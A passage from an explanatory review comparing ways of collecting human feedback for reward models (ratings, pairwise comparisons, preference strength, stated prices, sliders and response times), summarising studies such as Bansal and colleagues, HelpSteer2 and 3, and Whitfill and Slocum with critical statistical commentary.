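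The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For the human test, the researchers picked 500 pairs. Thirteen workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers merged three of the four judgments into one label. They converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 counted as equal.

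### Taking the 60% apart

The table gives the share of the 500 pairs that received each combination of verdicts.

| Verdict from ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats give the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45.0%, one format gives a winner and the other a tie. They give opposite winners for only 14.2%. When both formats give a winner, it is the same one 66% of the time.

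That is still weak agreement. If the two formats' results were unrelated but had the same numbers of ties and winners, they would agree on 33% of all pairs and on 50% of the pairs where both formats produce a winner.

Some of the ties may come from rounding. When Bansal and colleagues checked how well workers agreed, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, an answer rated 5, 5 and 6 would tie with one rated 5, 5 and 5. The ratings were also crowded, with about 80% of answers scoring above 4.

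People also disagree when they all use the same format. In the comparison group, the fourth worker matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so the two formats disagreed about as much as one worker disagreed with three others using the same format. This comparison makes the formats look slightly more consistent than they are, because the table compares two merged verdicts, which should be steadier than a single worker's. But much of the 60% disagreement between formats is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

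*MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study of chatbot answers in which two people comparing the same pairs agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. The 81% is well above the 66% agreement between formats. However, the earlier study compared different chatbots, while all of Bansal and colleagues' answers came from one small model and were probably harder to tell apart.

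Bansal and colleagues also had workers rate two answers side by side on the same scale from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, the verdict differed from the one based on separate ratings. The researchers think people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. But ordinary disagreement between workers could produce a similar number, and the researchers didn't report how much separate ratings change when new people repeat them.

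GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its verdicts differed on 58% of them. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same model gave both sets of verdicts. Only 8.9% were reversals, and most of the other disagreements involved a tie in one format. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded "equal" if the model's choice changed. In a small test with GPT-4, the verdicts differed between formats on 50% of pairs.

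### What the two groups noticed

Reversals were somewhat more common when the answers were close in quality. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when the two formats gave the same winner and 1.28 when they gave different ones. Length doesn't seem to have mattered, since preferred and rejected answers in the comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their judgments for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and naming each person only once. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was short and asked who was better at peeling oranges. The second was a long story that used both names repeatedly and included the answer to its question.

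Raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. They scored mostly by listing the requirements each answer had broken. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One said it made more sense, and the other found the first "kind of boring in comparison".

The researchers report that people rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. In this example, however, the comparison group liked the denser answer. There are too few explanations to treat either pattern as a general rule. A more modest reading fits the examples better, which is that raters check an answer against the instruction, while people comparing two answers look for differences between them. If both answers break the instruction, the main difference may be how interesting they are.

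The formats give similar results on easy questions. When one answer to a factual question was right and the other wrong, both groups gave the same reason for their judgments, and the two answers' ratings were far apart.

### From labels to a chatbot's answers

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format changes which answers a reward model scores highest. They used GPT-3.5 to produce 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, because human labels would have cost too much at that scale. They trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons, excluding ties, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the one each reward model scored highest. People then judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

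When people compared pairs, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half. The answers picked by the ratings model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison model won 45.1%. Comparisons therefore seemed to improve the win rate about twice as much as ratings did, by 11.2 points rather than 5.3.

This advantage disappeared when people rated the answers separately and the researchers counted the higher rating as a win. The improvement was then 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model. A developer who collects comparisons and evaluates with them could conclude that comparisons are the better training data, even though an evaluation with ratings would not show this.

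The human evidence for this effect is borderline. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the two win rates are treated as independent, the 5.9-point lead under comparisons is about twice its own standard error. The 0.7-point difference under ratings could easily be chance.

Tests with GPT-3.5 as the judge showed the same pattern more clearly. With a smaller type of reward model, the ratings model won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. To rule out the loss function as the cause, the researchers also converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, but each model still did better in its own format. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may simply have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format and then been evaluated by a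 judge with the same tendencies.

The study provides limited evidence about human labels because its reward models all learned from GPT-3.5's labels. It also had more comparisons than ratings to train on, but GPT-3.5 judged about 47% of the pairs equal, and removing those leaves roughly 24,600 comparisons, about the same as the number of ratings. Each comparison still covers two answers, and the comparisons cost $600 to collect, four times as much as the ratings.

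### Ratings and preferences from the same people

A fairer test needs human ratings and rankings of the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released such a dataset. Annotators saw a prompt and two answers, and first rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

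Here the formats matched closely, with the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlating at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, because these annotators saw both answers while rating them and gave the ratings and the preference in one sitting, so they could keep their judgments consistent. The two studies suggest that careful annotators can make the formats agree, and that separate groups of crowd workers won't do so on their own.

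Comparisons still added detail. Of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% had an overall preference. On a five-point scale, two mostly helpful answers get the same rating even if one is better. The research team's early experiments also suggested that preferences made by subtracting ratings are poor training data for a Bradley-Terry model.

Three to five people labelled each pair. Their agreement on preferences was moderate at first, at 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to a tie. Agreement rose to 0.88, but much of that increase is automatic because the filters remove disagreement, so 0.88 measures agreement only in the cleaned dataset.

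### Training on the strength of a preference

Wang and colleagues trained regression models on the ratings with squared error. They compared three losses for the preferences. Let d be the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The losses are as follows, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

| Loss | Formula | "Slightly better", d = 1 | "Much better", d = 1 | "Much better", d = 5 |
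|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | −ln σ(d − m) | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | −m ln σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The regular loss does not use preference strength. The margin loss requires a larger reward gap for a stronger preference, which treats the annotator's three levels as points on the reward scale. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the dataset three times.

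Scaling matters most when labels conflict. Suppose the network can't distinguish between two pairs of answers, but the annotator rated the first answer slightly better in one pair and the second answer much better in the other. The regular loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, while the scaled loss is lowest when it gives the second answer a 75% chance, because one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. With the scaled loss, the model's probabilities therefore no longer estimate how often people would choose each answer.

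All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The team also trained some Bradley-Terry models in two stages, first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences. The table shows their scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

| Training | Preferences or ratings alone | Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences |
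|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best ratings model and the best preference model differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training the preference model on regular comparisons, the usual choice, would have made ratings look better by 1.5 points. RewardBench tests models on pairs, so the ratings models did well on a test that matches the preference format.

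The two-stage model had the highest score, and a further adjustment to its weights raised that score to 94.1, the best of more than 140 reward models on the public ranking at the time. Because the model used both sets of labels, its score doesn't show which set a developer who can afford only one should buy.

The models differ more in what their scores mean. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful", so developers can filter a dataset with a fixed cut-off. The final two-stage model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed zero, as is usual after training on comparisons.

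### What the next HelpSteer dataset kept

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), consists of over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The annotators chose from the same six levels of preference and briefly explained their choices. The researchers trained their standard reward models with the scaled loss.

They also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models scored above 95% and formatting revealed the better answer in some of its pairs. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the earlier model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7%. On the pairs where the worse answer was longer or had more elaborate formatting, it scored 48.0%, slightly below chance. Differences of a few tenths on RewardBench are therefore a poor basis for choosing a format.

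Standard reward models trained on the new comparisons scored up to 82.4% on RM-Bench. Models that wrote a critique of an answer before scoring it reached 84.2%, and averaging 32 scores raised this to 85.5%, but each score took over 100 times as much computation. A standard model trained only on the older HelpSteer2 preferences reached 77.3%, above the two-stage model's 70.7%. But it started from a newer language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on ratings first still helps.

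When annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, they can use "better" and "much better" differently, a problem that simple comparisons avoid. In the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, most overall preferences clearly favoured one answer. In the multilingual part, as in HelpSteer2, they clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two labelling companies may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier.

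Neither explanation is enough by itself, because the company that labelled the general, science and code parts had also labelled HelpSteer2, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives more weight to groups that readily use strong ratings such as "much better". These ratings have no common unit, unlike the price someone would pay for the better answer.

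### The noise in each judgment

In tests, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that comparisons from people can contain more information than ratings (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*). This may seem odd, because two ratings show which answer scored higher, while one comparison isn't enough to recover the two ratings.

The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to judge which of two numbers was larger. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. For the taglines and search results, which have no right answer, "error" means disagreement between workers.

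| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
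| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. Someone can know that New York is farther from Los Angeles than from Boston without being able to estimate either distance. People evidently don't compare by estimating two numbers and subtracting, so asking for the numbers adds errors.

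A number can still be worth more than a comparison, because it also says how large the difference is. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for this. Suppose d items have true qualities that people either score, with random errors of standard deviation σ_c, or compare, with errors of standard deviation σ_o in the difference they perceive. With n judgments spread evenly, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is

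d σ_c² / n for scores, and between a · d σ_o² / n and b · d σ_o² / n for comparisons.

The numbers a and b depend on how widely the qualities vary relative to the noise, but not on n or d. For example, if people score 100 items 1,000 times in all with σ_c = 1, the average squared error is 0.1. Doubling the number of judgments halves it to 0.05, and the bounds for comparisons halve as well. A larger budget therefore doesn't systematically favour one format. Which format is more accurate depends on how noisy a single judgment is in each.

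A developer can't use the theorem to find the point where one format becomes better than the other, because b is at least 400,000 times a under the constants Shah and colleagues give. They advise collecting a few judgments in both formats on items with known answers, and measuring the noise before choosing.

They tried both formats on three of the tasks, using five workers at a time. For city distances, where numerical answers had been far noisier than comparisons, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, numerical answers gave slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

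This advice is harder to follow for chatbots, because most questions worth asking people about have no known answer. Developers can instead measure whether annotators agree, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. Annotators who all prefer confident answers will agree on a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Agreement and time in newer studies

Unlike Bansal and colleagues' study, two newer studies had the same people judge the same items in both formats. Both found higher agreement with comparisons than with ratings, though by different amounts.

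In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge translations in different formats. In one format, a translator marked and classified every error in a single translation, and software turned the errors into a score. In another, the translator saw two translations and picked the better one, or called them about the same. The same three people judged each translation in every format.

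On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, plain comparison raised agreement only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. A third format, in which translators marked errors in two translations side by side, raised it more, to 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. When two translations contained the same mistake, translators who saw them together were much more likely to mark it in both (68% of the time instead of 27% for Chinese to English).

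Plain comparison also produced more than twice as many ties as separate error marking, and the two formats agreed on only 55% of pairs. So experts, too, often contradict themselves when they judge the same translations in a different format. Some of this may be due to time, since the translators marked the single translations in 2023 and did the other tasks in 2024. Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than separate error marking. That saving wouldn't apply if comparison replaced a quick rating, which takes far less work than listing errors.

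Paintings allow a more direct test because people can rate them on an ordinary scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings from three genres, with five experts per genre. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. After two days' rest, they compared pairs from the same genre on the same qualities. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the judgments when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, and on 42.4% when the experts compared the paintings directly.

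The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though all of them could consult reference paintings for each level. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks may have helped comparisons, because the experts had already studied every painting by the time they compared them.

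Comparisons took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for ratings, because each expert compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings. The typical time for one judgment didn't differ much, at 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per painting, depending on the expert. A developer who needs a full ranking of many items can't assume that the format with quicker individual judgments will take less time overall.

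Whether rating or comparing is faster also depends on the task. Shah and colleagues' workers could take in two photographs at a glance, and the slow part was estimating an age. In White and colleagues' robot study, people rated faster than they compared because a rating required watching only one clip. Long chatbot answers are more like the clips, since an annotator has to read both before comparing them.

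Language models acting as judges also agree more when they compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models evaluated candidate answers to 300 requests for advice. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared answers directly and 0.36 when they scored each one separately. A standard formula shows what this costs. To reach a reliability of 0.8 by averaging, a judge with reliability r needs

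k = 0.8(1 − r) / (0.2r)

judgments per answer, which is about 7 for separate scores and 1.6 for comparisons. The comparisons also matched human majority rankings more often, 73% of the time against 63 to 69%, so the higher agreement wasn't just a shared bias.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested human annotators as a baseline for AI judges and found that the annotators also sometimes contradicted themselves within the comparison format, especially on harder questions.

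Developers can also use a few ratings to put comparisons on a fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and set the level of the scores using expert ratings of up to six paintings per genre and quality, on which the experts had largely agreed. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without those fixed points.

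White and colleagues also suggested the opposite order, starting with ratings. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. Ratings quickly produced a rough ordering of the items, and the more expensive comparisons were most useful for separating the best ones.

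## Asking how much better one answer is

When annotators can only pick the better answer, they record a corrected spelling mistake the same way as a corrected medical error. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that this makes comparisons the wrong data for choosing between language models, and they instead asked annotators to put a price on the difference between answers.

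| Prompt | Model with the better answer | How much better |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Everyday question | B | 0.2 |
| Another everyday question | B | 0.2 |

Comparisons record two wins for B and one for A. Adding up the differences in value gives 100 for A and 0.4 for B.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it gets. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares most about medical accuracy and the other about spelling. Their labels are identical, so any such algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

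The theorem assumes that a developer has a consistent preference over whole models. This means that the developer can rank any two models, the rankings never form a cycle, no model is infinitely better than another, and a preference between two models doesn't change when each is mixed with the same third model. Under these conditions, the value of a model is the sum of the rewards for its answers to each prompt. The theorem also assumes that each label records only which answer the developer prefers, without error. Because the theorem covers every possible preference, it shows that comparisons can fail but not how often they do.

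Training worsens the fit on some prompts to improve it on others. In one run with DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, the average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out examples.

### What choice frequencies reveal

Real choices are noisy, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the noise to measure strength of preference. The more often people pick one answer over another, the larger the gap in reward. The two developers in the proof would then produce different labels, because the one who cares more about medicine would pick the better medical answer more reliably. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person compared each pair many times, we could recover that person's values, up to a constant, provided the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning strength of preference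 from noisy comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies don't measure how much better one answer is. Nearly everyone prefers correctly spelled text to text with an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both choices are close to unanimous, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally large.

They add that real datasets usually contain one label per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly compensate by learning from many similar pairs, but large gaps in reward take a huge number of labels to measure. With a gap of 5 points, people should choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. If annotators misclick even 1% of the time, the two gaps look almost the same.

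Whitfill and Slocum's statistical evidence against Bradley-Terry is weaker. They say the model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths, and that the prices they collected are more tightly clustered than that. But the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes how choices vary when people judge the same pair repeatedly, and doesn't restrict how strengths vary from one pair to another.

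### Putting a price on the better answer

Annotators put the better answer on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. An illustration in the paper shows annotators dividing a fixed budget among all the prompts, which would force them to weigh improvements against each other. However, the paper's description of the instructions doesn't mention a budget, and its conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work. The researchers also tried asking annotators to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the final dataset mixes both kinds of label.

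Software divides each person's amounts by their standard deviation. If an annotator's amounts have a standard deviation of $4, a payment of $10 becomes 2.5. The reward model then trains with squared error on the difference between two answers:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the rescaled payment. If w is 2.5 and the predicted gap is 1, the loss is 2.25. It falls to zero when the gap reaches 2.5.

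Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the best available model if the data include an accurate price for every pair of answers to every prompt. They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much that person has already spent. No real dataset covers every pair, so the network has to generalise.

The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a collection released by Anthropic. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They said adding a price made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

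In the paper's example of a high price, an annotator valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 more than the alternative, which consisted only of "#NAME?". Spreadsheets display this error when they mistake text for a formula, so the original answer was probably lost in processing. In the example of a low price, 0.13 separates two reasonable definitions of a nuclear family. Both prices make sense, but "much better" and "slightly better" would have recorded the same thing.

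### Stable prices and comparable people

Annotators only said what they would pay, and no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If annotators exaggerate every amount by the same factor, dividing the amounts by their standard deviation removes the exaggeration. Dividing doesn't fix the problem if they exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement, such as medical ones.

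Only one annotator priced each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time, but the paper doesn't specify whether they agreed on the winner or on the amount. It also doesn't report whether annotators gave the same price when shown the same pair again.

People also value money differently. Someone with a high income may offer $20 for an improvement that a student prices at $2. Rescaling each annotator's prices to the same standard deviation removes this difference, but it assumes that everyone cares equally, on average, about the pairs they judged. If one annotator sees mostly medical questions and gives prices with a standard deviation of $50, while another sees mostly spelling corrections and gives prices with a standard deviation of $1, then a $50 medical correction and a $1 spelling correction both count as 1 after rescaling. This loses the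 difference in importance that prices were supposed to capture. Giving each annotator a random mix of prompts would make this less likely.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the rescaling with a proof that multiplying all rewards by one constant doesn't change which model is best, but the proof doesn't cover using a different constant for each annotator. They also say they want to learn the developer's preference, not an average of the public's. But five other people supplied the prices, and an annotator who doesn't recognise dangerous medical advice won't pay much to avoid it.

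### Did prices train a better model?

Whitfill and Slocum trained language models with ordinary DPO and with a version that fits the gap between two answers' rewards to the price annotators would pay. On new pairs, this version predicted that price with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO.

This measure favours the model trained on prices, because its training reduces squared error on prices. Suppose payments average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the DPO model's predictions have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.3 with the payments. Its mean squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. Multiplying every prediction by 0.3 lowers the error to 0.91, a drop of 35%, without changing which answer the model ranks higher in any pair. Whitfill and Slocum matched the spread of the payments to that of Bradley-Terry rewards before training, but squared-error training also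 makes a model's predictions smaller when it is uncertain, which DPO doesn't do.

A fairer test would ignore the scale of the rewards. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between answers, regardless of which answer wins. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change this correlation.

Another of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments avoids the scale problem and tests their argument more directly. Annotators gave choices and prices for three prompts on which two models differed, then said which whole model they preferred. Each training method adjusted a single number, the share of each model in a mixture. Training on prices gave more weight to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which prices got 44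 right and choices got 16 right. (The totals overlap because either answer counted as right when the annotator had no preference.)

This is the best evidence in the paper that prices contain useful information that choices lack. But the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results looked promising, which may exaggerate the difference.

They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied the exact gap between answers. Training on the gaps gave 50% higher average reward than training on the winners alone, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. These labels contained no human error, so the result shows what perfect information about preference strength could add. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues had found that comparisons worked better than exact returns on simulated robots.

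The last experiment trained a chatbot on the prices people gave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
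| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that prices focus training on what matters. The results fit that conclusion, but guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much about which answer people prefer. The style scores equal 6/9 and 5/9, so the style test may have included very few pairs. The Arena-Hard score is 55% higher, but that is a difference of only 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error.

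The results also depended heavily on a training setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. At one value of this setting, the model trained on choices scored 50% on new pairs and the model trained on prices scored 65%. At another, both scored 34%, well below chance. Training on prices never did worse than training on choices in these checks, but these large swings make the size of the benefit uncertain. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models differed by less than half a point.

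### Sliders and graded scales

Annotators can also use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one option. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider between two clips of a robot serving a drink. In their model, the slider moves in proportion to the difference in reward until it reaches the end. If a difference of 7 points moves the slider to the end, a difference of 3.5 moves it halfway, and a difference of 100 also moves it to the end.

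A slider position short of the end gives an equation that the reward must satisfy, so it narrows down the possible rewards much faster than an ordinary choice. In a driving simulation with 20 questions, sliders raised the similarity between the learned and true reward weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

Wilde and colleagues then tested sliders on 18 people in one study and 14 in another. Rewards learned from sliders predicted people's later answers better than rewards learned from choices. In the main analysis, those later answers were also slider positions, so this test had the same bias as the squared error on prices. Participants didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher after using sliders than after making choices. They found choosing slightly easier than using the slider, and didn't find the slider more expressive.

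Language-model developers more often ask annotators to rate the difference using a few verbal levels. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and asked whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta trained the reward model with a margin loss, which requires a larger reward gap for a stronger preference. The table shows the model's accuracy with margins of up to 1 point, up to 3 points, and no margin.

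| Strength of preference | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on the clearest pairs, but only by 1.6 points. They also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, especially when the margins were large. Meta's researchers warned that this could affect later training, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew, and using preference strength has not become standard practice.

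The margin sizes are also arbitrary, as are the multipliers in scaled Bradley-Terry and the probabilities in soft labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between levels from the data (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026). If s is the reward gap and a level covers gaps from a to b, the level's probability is σ(b − s) − σ(a − s), where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. With s = 1 and "slightly better" running from 0.5 to 1.5, this gives 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Training adjusts the boundaries and the rewards together, so nobody has to decide how much larger "much better" is than "slightly better".

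Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions of this method against margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using three language models and two HelpSteer datasets. Their best version had the highest average score in seven of twelve comparisons. It predicted the exact strength of preference for 30% of held-out pairs and came within one level for 73%. The older reward models, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%.

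They also found that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average reward gap was 87% smaller than with ordinary Bradley-Terry. Some of that reduction may come from a smaller reward scale, because the method penalises large boundary values. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell by 35%.

Whitfill and Slocum object to rating scales because a score of 5 isn't five times as good as a score of 1. Learned boundaries avoid that assumption, but the top level still has no upper limit. In the medical example, counting "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3 gives A a 3 to 2 win, so even this crude scale picks the right model. If B had two more small wins, it would lead 4 to 3, although the true values would be 100 for A and 0.8 for B. They compared prices only with plain choices, so their experiments don't show how often this matters in practice, or whether prices work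 better than a graded scale.

### Response times and agreement

People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, and software can record the time without asking them anything. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence builds up noisily in favour of one option, at a speed equal to the difference in reward r. The person decides when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then with a threshold of 1,

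r = average choice / average response time.

| Difference in reward | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.200 |

As the difference in reward grows from 3 to 5, the choices barely change, but the average response time falls by 40%. Response times can therefore help distinguish between strong preferences when choice frequencies can't. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times avoids this. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same psychological model to show that response times can help a reward model adapt to new people when choices alone aren't enough.

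These results depend on the drift-diffusion model being right, and it has some support from people's behaviour. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between sooner and later rewards.

Response times were much less useful for chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair from a pool of 227 crowd workers. Their method sorts comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model so that its reward gaps follow the same order. It compares response times only within each annotator, because some people work faster than others. In simulations, the method needed only 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry to reach the same results, but it performed poorly with the crowd workers'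 real response times.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate strength, judge separate qualities and explain their choices. Reading time is another likely problem, since a long answer takes longer to judge even when the choice is easy. The researchers grouped comparisons to correct for length, but this wasn't enough.

Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is a choice frequency, so this result supports the idea that choice frequencies reveal the strength of a preference when each pair has several labels. But agreement is free only if a developer has already paid for those labels. It also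 has the weakness Whitfill and Slocum describe, because all four annotators would probably agree about an obvious spelling mistake.

### When people want different things

Choice frequencies are harder to interpret when they come from different people. Suppose 30% of users get a value of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while 70% get 0 from A and 0.2 from B. The average value is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with value differences multiplied by 5, B still wins 51.4% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons gives B the higher score, because a small preference held by many outweighs a strong one held by fewer.

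Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the best possible average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves. In the example, it is 0.30/0.14, or 2.1. They prove that if each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

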